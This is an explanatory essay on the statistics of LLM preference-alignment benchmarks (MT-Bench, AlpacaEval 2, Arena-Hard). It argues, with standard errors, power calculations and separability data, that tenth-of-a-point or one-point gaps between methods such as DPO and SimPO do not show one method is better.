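# Whether small differences in MT-Bench score or benchmark win rate show that one alignment method is better than another

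## The benchmarks, the methods and the claim to be tested

An alignment method is a training procedure that adjusts a language model towards the responses people prefer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is the best known of the methods that need little compute, and researchers have since proposed many variants. To show that a variant is an improvement, they usually train a model with each method, give every model the same public set of prompts, and have a stronger language model, the judge, score the responses. Papers often use three benchmarks of this kind, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The methods often differ by only a tenth of a point on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, or by about one percentage point of win rate on the other two, and researchers often present these differences as evidence that the new method is better.

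In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their own method, also called LSC-DPO, adjusts one of DPO's settings during training. Each row below is a checkpoint, meaning the model produced by a single training run. The rows show the starting checkpoint (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training), DPO, and the six methods with the highest MT-Bench scores.

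| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 19.2 | 17.7 | 6.6 |
| β-DPO | 16.6 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| KTO | 16.9 | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| R-DPO | 19.5 | 18.2 | 6.8 |
| ε-DPO | 19.6 | 17.6 | 6.9 |
| SimPO | 19.7 | 19.2 | 6.9 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Six methods score 6.8 or 6.9 on MT-Bench. Because the scores are rounded to one decimal, the unrounded scores behind a 6.8 and a 6.9 could differ by almost 0.2 or hardly at all. Qu and colleagues write that LSC-DPO "achieves the strongest overall performance", based on a tie for first place on MT-Bench and a three-point lead on AlpacaEval 2. Preference training clearly had an effect, because every method shown beats the SFT model by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2. It is much harder to tell whether SimPO is better than KTO, or LSC-DPO better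 than SimPO, from these scores, which are reported without any estimate of error.

Close results like this one are common. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), whose training setup many later papers copy, compared nine methods on an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, and five of them tied at 7.0 on MT-Bench. The paper concedes that minor MT-Bench differences may be due to randomness. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports two decimals, which puts KTO (6.03) ahead of IPO (6.01), though the two would tie at one decimal. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the proposed method leads on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.55 points in raw win rate and 0.66 in length-controlled win rate, and on Arena-Hard by a larger margin of 2.6 points.

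### How the methods work

All these methods learn from human or machine preferences, mostly in the form of preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. UltraFeedback, the collection behind most of the results above, holds about 61,000 pairs. Language models rated the candidate responses, and the higher-rated response in each pair counts as the winner. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. DPO does without the reward model and minimises a loss on the pairs themselves:

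$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big)$$

Here $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the change in a response's log probability due to training, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far training has shifted probability towards the winning response and away from the losing one. At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the winning response and halves that of the losing one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.626. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss flattens as the shift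 grows.

SimPO drops the frozen copy and compares the average log probability per token, requiring the winner's to exceed the loser's by a fixed margin. IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared error that pulls the shift towards a set target. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. ORPO also works without a frozen copy, and adds a term to the ordinary supervised loss that compares the odds of the winner with those of the loser. In a typical comparison, the methods share a starting checkpoint and a source of data and differ in little more than the loss, so small true differences between them would not be surprising.

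### How each benchmark turns responses into a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM, and humanities and social science. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that each sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, originally GPT-4, grades the answer in each turn from 1 to 10, and the benchmark score is the average of the 160 grades.

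The judge grades each response on an absolute scale, without comparing it with another model's. Zheng and colleagues warned that this kind of grading may miss subtle differences between two models and may shift when the judge changes. Meng and colleagues used two judges, and both the scores and the rankings did shift. Their SimPO checkpoint from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 8.0 with GPT-4 as judge and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. IPO had the highest score with GPT-4, 8.3, but tied for first with GPT-4 Turbo. The starting checkpoint scored a tenth of a point above SimPO with GPT-4 and a tenth below it with GPT-4 Turbo.

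AlpacaEval 2 uses comparisons instead of absolute grades. For each of its 805 prompts, the judge compares a response from the tested checkpoint with one from a baseline model, shown in random order. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline for every checkpoint. The judge outputs the probability that the checkpoint's response is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. The baseline compared with itself would get 50%.

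Judges tend to favour long responses, and model builders can exploit that. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore fitted a regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline model held fixed, it has the form

$$P(\text{tested checkpoint preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right) + \psi \gamma_x\right)$$

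where $\theta$ stands for the checkpoint's general strength, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. The result estimates what the win rate would have been with responses of equal length.

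Length control removes most of the effect of response length on win rate, but not all of it. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to be detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The two win rates can also differ widely for the same checkpoint, so a gap between methods on one may not appear on the other. The method of Pang and colleagues, for example, has a raw win rate of 36.65% and a length-controlled one of 14.42%.

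Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the questions for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, discarded the weak ones, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topic clusters, 500 in all. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, first writes its own solution. It then compares the tested checkpoint's response with that of the baseline model, GPT-4-0314 (an early version of GPT-4), and rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the responses reversed, because judges often favour one position. The 1,000 judgments are fed into a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model that infers each contestant's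 strength from pairwise results, with heavy losses weighted more than narrow ones. This gives a win rate against the baseline model, with a confidence interval.

### Versions and judges in recent papers

Scores on the same benchmark may now come from different judges or baseline models. Arena-Hard's own page for version 0.1, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, still lists GPT-4 Turbo as judge and GPT-4-0314 as baseline model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 26 March 2026 for GPT-4-0314 and for gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo behind most of the published scores. Researchers can still use saved responses from a retired baseline model, but they cannot use a retired judge to grade new ones. The 2025 paper that introduced ε-DPO could still use the original Arena-Hard judge. Papers from 2026 use different setups. *ξ-DPO* (2026) keeps the traditional one, with GPT-4 Turbo for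 AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4 for MT-Bench. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for all three benchmarks to save money. *SLIME* (2026) uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the default baseline model for Arena-Hard. For models with 4 billion parameters, which o3-mini beats too easily, it uses an untuned Gemma model of the same size instead.

These substitutions can change which method scores higher. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) compared their reproduction of SimPO with UIDPO, a SimPO variant that rewards a particular distribution of information across a response. They evaluated the same pair of checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.9 points higher with GPT-4 Turbo as judge (51.9% to 49.0%), while UIDPO's was 2.4 points higher with the open model Llama-3.3 70B (63.2% to 60.8%).

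An even sharper reversal appears in an appendix by Qu and colleagues, though its cause is unclear. They ran the Llama-3-8B checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released on Arena-Hard v0.1, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The SFT checkpoint scored 26.4%, higher than all eight preference-trained checkpoints, including SimPO at 20.1% and DPO at 16.3%. Two years earlier, Meng and colleagues had reported 3.3% for SFT, 23.4% for SimPO and 15.9% for DPO with the original judge. Pang and colleagues also ran the released checkpoints on v0.1 with GPT-4.1, but found SFT last at 3.9%, with DPO at 20.4% and SimPO at 20.2%. Something besides the choice of judge must therefore differ between the Qu and Pang evaluations, perhaps the prompt format or the generation settings.

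Scores are therefore comparable only if they share the benchmark version, judge, baseline model and evaluation code. Even scores in a single table may not share all of these. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), all twelve AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench figures for DPO are identical to those Meng and colleagues reported in 2024. The figures were most likely copied, in which case the table compares newer checkpoints with an older measurement.

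### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Even when the version, the judge and everything else match, the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 are only a sample of what people might ask, and a different 805 would give the same checkpoint a somewhat different win rate. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data. For an average over $n$ independent prompts, it equals $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual scores, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

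Li and Xu are among the few who report standard errors with win rates. Their best Llama-3-8B checkpoint has a raw win rate of 56.2%, with Llama-3.3 70B as judge, and a standard error of 1.75 points. If the judge strongly prefers one response on nearly every prompt, the individual scores are nearly all 0 or 100, and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{56.2 \times 43.8} \approx 49.6$. Dividing this by the square root of the number of prompts, $\sqrt{805} \approx 28.4$, gives the standard error of 1.75.

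A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For an average like this one, it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 52.8% to 59.6%. This interval describes one checkpoint. A claim about two checkpoints depends on the gap between their scores, which has its own standard error.

Li and Xu also trained a checkpoint with the same method but one setting changed. It scored 54.2%, with a standard error of 1.76. The two scores differ by 2.0 points. If they came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{1.75^2 + 1.76^2} \approx 2.5$ points, larger than the gap itself. The p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large in either direction if the true gap were zero, would be about 0.42. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if the p-value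 is below 0.05. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore often differ by two points or more on 805 prompts.

The p-value of 0.42 means that this measurement gives little reason to think the checkpoints differ. It does not show that they are equal, and it is not a 42% probability that they are. The calculation probably overstates the standard error somewhat, because both checkpoints answered the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt usually gives a smaller one. That comparison requires the individual scores, which papers rarely report.

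### From "A scored higher" to "method A is better"

The step from a higher score to a better method needs five premises.

1. The gap exceeds prompt-sampling error, so that a fresh set of similar prompts would probably show it too.
2. The gap exceeds the noise of generation, judging and training. It would survive if the researchers sampled new responses, queried the judge again, or retrained with another training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data.
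3. The judge's preference tracks quality, and does not merely reward length or a familiar style.
4. The winner was not picked by luck from among many settings, checkpoints or benchmarks.
5. The method caused the gap, and not better tuning or better data on the winner's side.

Li and Xu's standard errors address only the first premise. An interval computed from one set of responses and one set of judgments treats the trained checkpoint as fixed, so it does not measure how results would vary with a second training run, even if a thousand prompts were added. Based on the variation they observed across training and AlpacaEval 2 together, Li and Xu estimated an error of about ±2.5 points, and they described UIDPO and SimPO as comparable.

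Problems with the fifth premise can outweigh all the others. Li and Xu trained SimPO from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on a public preference dataset and measured a length-controlled win rate of 51.9%. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports only 25.91% on the same metric for SimPO trained from the same model on the same dataset. This 26-point gap, due to some mixture of tuning, judge and software, is about forty times as large as the 0.66-point lead that the paper's own method has over SimPO. That lead therefore doesn't show whether the new method would still be ahead of a SimPO checkpoint as strong as Li and Xu's.

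The usual wording conflates two claims. The first, "this checkpoint scores higher than that one", compares two particular sets of weights. Someone choosing which of two released models to download needs only this claim, and the first three premises are enough to support it if there is also some assurance that the result was not a lucky pick. For that choice, it doesn't matter whether the better model leads because of its loss function or a well-chosen learning rate. The second claim, "method A is better than method B", is a prediction about training runs that nobody has done yet, with other seeds, other starting models and other data. One checkpoint per method is a sample of one from each of the two populations of runs that this claim compares.

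Results from Qu and colleagues show how little we can conclude from one such sample. On Llama-3-8B, their SimPO checkpoint leads DPO by 0.5 points in length-controlled win rate. On Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, DPO leads SimPO by 0.4 points. Changing a single setting had a much larger effect than either gap. When they raised DPO's initial $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on Llama-3-8B, its win rate fell from 19.2% to 10.4%. If they had reported DPO only at the higher value, SimPO would have appeared to lead by nine points, which would have looked like strong evidence that it was the better method.

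Finally, a detectable gap may not matter to users. With enough prompts and training runs, researchers can detect any nonzero difference, but a benchmark with 80 questions can easily miss an improvement that people would notice. How large a gap must be to matter depends on how the model will be used, and the scores alone can't settle it. For scale, Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna, an early open chatbot, in two sizes, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its MT-Bench score from 6.00 to 6.39. A tenth of a point is about a quarter of that increase.

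A one-point gap in raw win rate between two checkpoints means that the judge prefers one checkpoint's responses to those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4-0314, on one more prompt per hundred. For someone who asks twenty questions a day, that difference would come up about once in five days. The judge never compares the two checkpoints' responses directly, so the gap doesn't show how often one checkpoint beats the other, which is what a person choosing between them would want to know.

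## What a 0.02-point gap on MT-Bench amounts to

An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 grades, two for each of 80 questions. Raising one grade by one point raises the score by 1/160, or 0.00625, so a gap of 0.02 is about three grade points in total. If the judge gave a single answer an 8 instead of a 5, the score would rise by about 0.019.

Published comparisons do contain gaps of this size. KTO's lead over IPO in the results of Pang and colleagues, 6.03 to 6.01, is one. If all the grades were whole numbers, KTO's added up to 964 or 965 and IPO's to 961 or 962, so two to four points separate the methods. (The judge's standard prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10 and gives 5 as an example, without ruling out half points.)

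The original results of Zheng and colleagues include similar cases. Three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, trained on 4.8 million, 184 million and 370 million tokens of conversation, scored 5.95, 6.04 and 6.00. The third version had twice as much training data as the second, but its score was 0.04 lower, a difference of about six points in total across 160 grades. The extra data may have done slight harm, but a difference this small is weak evidence of it. Alpaca, another early chatbot, scored 4.54 with 7 billion parameters and 4.53 with 13 billion, although the larger version did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (48.1% compared with 40.1%).

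To tell whether chance could produce a gap of three points, we need to know how much the gap would vary from one set of 80 questions to another.

### The standard error of a difference

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard statistics of experiments to language model benchmarks, treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. This is only partly true of MT-Bench, because people wrote its 80 questions by hand. But without some assumption of this kind, a score would describe only those 80 questions. That is sometimes enough, as in the example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) of a driving theory test where the whole aim is to know a published list of questions, but developers don't train chatbots just to answer the questions in MT-Bench.

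The standard error of an average is $s/\sqrt{n}$ because the variances of independent scores add. If checkpoint A's scores have variance $\text{Var}(A) = s^2$, the sum of $n$ independent scores has variance $n\,\text{Var}(A)$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\text{Var}(A)/n$, whose square root is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

The same reasoning works for a comparison. If checkpoint B answered the same questions, we can subtract its score from A's on each one and average the differences. This average, the paired difference, equals the gap between the two benchmark scores, but its standard error depends on how much the differences vary:

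$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B), \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(A-B)}{n}}$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(A,B)$, is positive when both checkpoints tend to score high on the same questions and low on the same questions. This can greatly reduce the standard error of the gap, as an invented example with four questions shows. Say A scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and B scores 8, 8, 5 and 3. A leads by half a point on average. The scores have variances of 7 and 6, so if we ignored the pairing, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{13/4} \approx 1.8$, far larger than the gap. But nearly all of that variation comes from the questions, such as the last one, on which both checkpoints score only 3. The differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a variance of only 0.33, so the paired standard error is 0.29.

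Pairing helps less in practice. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, is typical. Wang calculates that for two models that each solve about half of it, a gap must reach about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing, and about 8 with it. He also compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results, and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models is about equal to the variance of one model's scores. If both models' scores vary equally, this means their correlation is about 0.5. He derived the rule from tasks with right and wrong answers, and a judge's grades may behave somewhat differently. Two checkpoints trained from the same starting model may also be more alike than the pairs he studied, in which case pairing would help more.

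Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. He illustrates why with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 percentage points (standard error 2.1) and 2.7 points (standard error 1.7). Galleon leads on the third, which has 5,000 questions, by 2.5 points (standard error 0.7). Counting wins would favor Dreadnought, even though Galleon's lead, the smallest of the three, is the only one that is statistically significant.

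### Why the two turns count as one question

The formula for the standard error assumes that the scores being averaged are independent. MT-Bench's 160 grades are not, because the second turn of each question builds on the first. In one mathematics question, the model must evaluate a function at a point and then find where the same function equals zero. A checkpoint that misunderstands the function is likely to lose points in both turns. The judge also sees the first answer when it grades the second.

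This is easy to overlook. LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench, announced the benchmark in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) as a set of 160 questions, but for statistical purposes it has 80.

Scores that belong together in this way form a cluster. For $n$ scores in clusters, Miller gives a corrected standard error, which can be written as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

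where $D_c$ is the total deviation of cluster $c$: subtract the overall average from each score in the cluster and add up the results. When scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

If a cluster holds $m$ scores and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For the two turns of MT-Bench, this is $1 + \rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, an interval computed as if the 160 grades were independent is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22. If the second grade always repeated the first, the factor would be 1.41. The simplest remedy is to average the two grades for each question and then use the formula for 80 independent scores, which gives the right answer whatever the correlation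 is. In a comparison of two checkpoints, the relevant correlation is between their difference in the first turn and their difference in the second.

The correction is larger on benchmarks with bigger clusters. In results from Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which poses each math problem in many languages. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

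*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that confidence intervals that ignore clusters can be too narrow. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers, and measured how much a small model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 with ten problems from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

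MT-Bench's eight categories do not need the same correction, because a different edition of the benchmark would presumably also have ten questions per category, keeping the mix fixed. When Qiu held the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed on another mathematics benchmark, ordinary intervals were, if anything, slightly too wide. Arena-Hard does have small clusters, because its developers drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

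Some recent benchmarks handle all of this correctly. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data about the Earth, scores many steps within each task and estimates error by bootstrapping whole tasks. It draws tasks at random, with repetition, recalculates the average, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the average varies. To compare two models, it bootstraps their differences on the same tasks. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and model reasoning, has only 37 questions and reports a standard deviation of 0.89 per question, which gives a standard error of $0.89/\sqrt{37} \approx 0.15$. Adding the variation between repeated runs raises this to 0.17. Anyone who has the individual scores can do the same for MT-Bench in a few lines of code.

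### The smallest gap that 80 questions can detect

Suppose the difference between two checkpoints' scores on a question, averaged over its two turns, has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over MT-Bench's 80 questions, the standard error of the gap is then $1.5/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.17$, so an observed gap of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.35. The true gap could plausibly be almost as large as the 0.39 points between the two sizes of Vicuna, in either direction. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap of at least 0.02 in one direction or the other would still occur about nine times in ten.

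A test can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a gap that is real. The probability that it finds a true gap of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To be significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors, and the number of questions needed to detect a true gap of $\delta$ is

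$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With $s = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.02$, this comes to about 44,000 questions, or 550 times the length of MT-Bench.

With 80 questions, a test would give a significant result about 5.2% of the time if two checkpoints truly differed by 0.02, and 5% of the time if they were equally good, so it could barely distinguish the two cases. When the true gap is 0.02, any significant result would show a gap of at least 0.33, sixteen times the true one, and more than a third of these results would favour the worse checkpoint.

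The standard deviation of 1.5 is an assumption. Researchers could replace it with a measured value, because GPT-4's grades for 34 chat models on all 80 conversations are public, and Stanford AIMS's *MT-Bench* page catalogues them. Those models mostly differ from one another more than two checkpoints from the same starting model do, so the true value for a comparison of alignment methods could be lower. Even so, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 20,000 questions with a standard deviation of 1.0, and about 4,900 with 0.5.

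No standard deviation would be low enough to make this gap significant. With whole-number grades, a total lead of three points gives the smallest p-value when the checkpoints tie on 77 questions and the leader is one point ahead on each of the other three. If the checkpoints were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to lead on any of those three questions, and the same checkpoint would lead on all three one time in four. The p-value is therefore 0.25. A lead can be significant only if it reaches six points, or 0.0375 on the benchmark's scale, and even then the leader must be one point ahead on six questions and tie on the other 74.

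The table below shows how the minimum detectable difference falls as the number of prompts rises from MT-Bench's 80 to Arena-Hard's 500 and AlpacaEval 2's 805. The columns in grade points treat the larger prompt counts as longer versions of MT-Bench and assume a standard deviation of 1.5. The last two columns are for raw win rates and assume standard deviations of 50 and 25 percentage points. The value of 50 is roughly what Wang's rule of thumb suggests when checkpoints win about half the time, and 25 illustrates two checkpoints that get the same verdict on most prompts.

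| Prompts | 95% interval, grade points | Minimum detectable difference, grade points | Minimum detectable difference in win rate, standard deviation 50 | Minimum detectable difference in win rate, standard deviation 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±0.33 | 0.47 | 15.7 points | 7.8 points |
| 500 | ±0.13 | 0.19 | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 805 | ±0.10 | 0.15 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |

Ten times as many prompts make the detectable difference only about three times smaller. None of the three benchmarks has enough prompts to reliably detect a true win-rate gap of one percentage point. That would take roughly 20,000 prompts if the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, or 4,900 if it is 25. Miller similarly found, in a worked example with plausible numbers, that detecting a difference of three percentage points took 969 questions. He advises developers to give new benchmarks at least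 1,000.

These figures allow a rough check of published results that lack error estimates. In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, LSC-DPO had a raw win rate of 21.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.2% for SimPO. Scores that average 21.1% can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{21.1 \times 78.9} \approx 41$ points. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the gap is about $41/\sqrt{805} \approx 1.4$ points. The lead of 1.9 points is 1.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.19. The lead may well be real, but prompt sampling alone could easily explain it. This shortcut is less reliable for length-controlled win rates, which come from a regression instead of a plain average.

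### Where the normal approximation is weak

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. Miller relies on this theorem throughout. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tens of thousands of benchmark results for which they knew the true accuracy and counted how often the confidence intervals contained it. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, even less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

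The normal approximation is especially weak for the right-or-wrong answers used in their simulations, because a model that gets every question right has a standard deviation of zero and its interval shrinks to a point. Grades from 1 to 10 rarely cause so severe a problem. For 80 differences that are not too skewed, the usual small-sample correction, Student's t-distribution, only raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.99. The approximation is still poor when nearly all the differences are zero. If one checkpoint led by one grade point on four questions and tied on the other 76, the normal formula would give a p-value of about 0.04, which would count as significant, whereas counting the possible outcomes, as above, gives 0.125.

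The dispute matters little for MT-Bench's overall score. Both errors that Bowyer and colleagues describe make intervals too narrow, and a 0.02-point gap is far from significant even with the narrower interval.

The problem is more serious for individual categories, which have only ten questions each. Researchers often plot category scores on a radar chart to identify strengths and weaknesses. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) does this for several alignment methods. It praises one for its writing and another for its balance across categories, and describes MT-Bench as "a robust mechanism to gauge alignment effectiveness". With a standard deviation of 1.5 and the multiplier for ten questions, 2.26, the 95% interval for a gap in one category is ±1.07 grade points. Comparing several methods across eight categories also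 makes it more likely that a striking pattern will appear by chance.

### How well MT-Bench separates real models

The calculations so far use an assumed standard deviation, but when Li and colleagues introduced Arena-Hard, they directly measured how well all three benchmarks distinguish between models. They took the 20 models ranked highest on Chatbot Arena in April 2024 that also appeared on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. These ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to older open models such as Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-70B. For each model and benchmark, they bootstrapped the judgments 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval. They defined separability as the percentage of the 190 pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap.

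| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% (43 pairs) | 83.2% (158 pairs) | 87.4% (166 pairs) |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.069 |

On MT-Bench, the intervals overlapped for 147 pairs of models, even though the models came from different companies, differed in size, and were in some cases a generation apart. Checkpoints that share a starting model and most of their training usually score closer together, so they are harder to separate. The result probably understates how well MT-Bench can separate models, because requiring that intervals not overlap is stricter than a paired test. But if the bootstrap drew the two turns of a question separately, the intervals were too narrow and the true separability is lower than the result suggests.

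Li and colleagues had an interest in making Arena-Hard look good, and they devised the measure themselves. But three of them, Chiang, Gonzalez and Stoica, had helped create MT-Bench, so they were also criticising their own earlier work. The difference is also too large to depend much on exactly how the measure is defined.

The number of prompts is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues also built two sets of 250 prompts from another collection of user conversations, one chosen at random and one selected for hard, specific prompts. Separability was 75.6% for the random set and 86.7% for the selected one, so difficult prompts help, but even the random set did far better than MT-Bench. The random set had more prompts than MT-Bench and used comparisons with a baseline model instead of absolute grades. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

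In the paper that introduced SimPO, Meng and colleagues warned that MT-Bench had "poor separability across different methods", which they attributed to the small number of questions and the grading of single answers. Their own results support this. They compared SimPO with DPO on four starting models, and SimPO led by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, the two methods tied to one decimal place on all four models, at 7.3, 7.6, 7.7 and 8.0. Either MT-Bench failed to detect a real improvement, or SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 came from something that GPT-4 did not reward when it graded answers one at a time. We can't tell which from the tie alone, because a test with so little power would often produce a tie even if SimPO were clearly better.

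Another of their experiments suggests that MT-Bench can also miss large changes. They removed SimPO's division by response length and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The retrained model wrote long, repetitive responses, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.0 to 5.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but stayed at 7.3 with GPT-4 as judge.

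### What MT-Bench can still detect

Despite their own warning, Meng and colleagues reported MT-Bench scores, citing its wide use. Many later papers have done the same. A common defence, reasonable up to a point, is that the scores allow comparison with older work. MT-Bench is also cheap, at about $10 per model by Li and colleagues' estimate, and it tests multi-turn conversations, which Arena-Hard does not.

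Comparing scores with those in older papers is even less precise than comparing them within one paper. Both sets of scores have to come from the same judge, which is difficult now that OpenAI has retired old versions of GPT-4. And if the older paper published only averages, nobody can pair the scores by question. Under Wang's rule, losing the pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$, which widens the interval from ±0.33 to about ±0.46. The comparison can then show whether a new checkpoint is in the same range as an old one, but it can't rank two checkpoints that are a tenth of a point apart.

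A small lead on several starting models is better evidence than a small lead on one, especially because it is less likely to depend on one lucky training run. But every comparison uses the same 80 questions. If those questions happen to suit one method's style, that method will have an advantage in every comparison, so four small leads are weaker evidence than four small leads on separate sets of questions would be.

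MT-Bench does detect large differences. The rank correlations in the table above show that it orders a broad range of models much as human voters do. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of predictions about which of two models voters prefer, is slightly better than AlpacaEval 2's. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes MT-Bench as underconfident, meaning its predictions tend to be uncertain even when one model is clearly better. This may have helped its Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A benchmark can therefore rank models roughly correctly and still give very little information about any close pair.

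Zheng and colleagues reported scores of 6.39 for Vicuna-13B, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. Each model is more than a point above the last, which is at least six standard errors in the worked example. Preference training can produce gaps of this size too. When Meng and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B model with only supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised its score from 5.2 to 6.5 and SimPO raised it to 6.6. The increase with DPO is good evidence that it improved the model by the judge's standards, but the 0.1-point difference between DPO and SimPO is well within the error. MT-Bench can also reveal serious problems, since a checkpoint that drops by a full point has probably been damaged in training.

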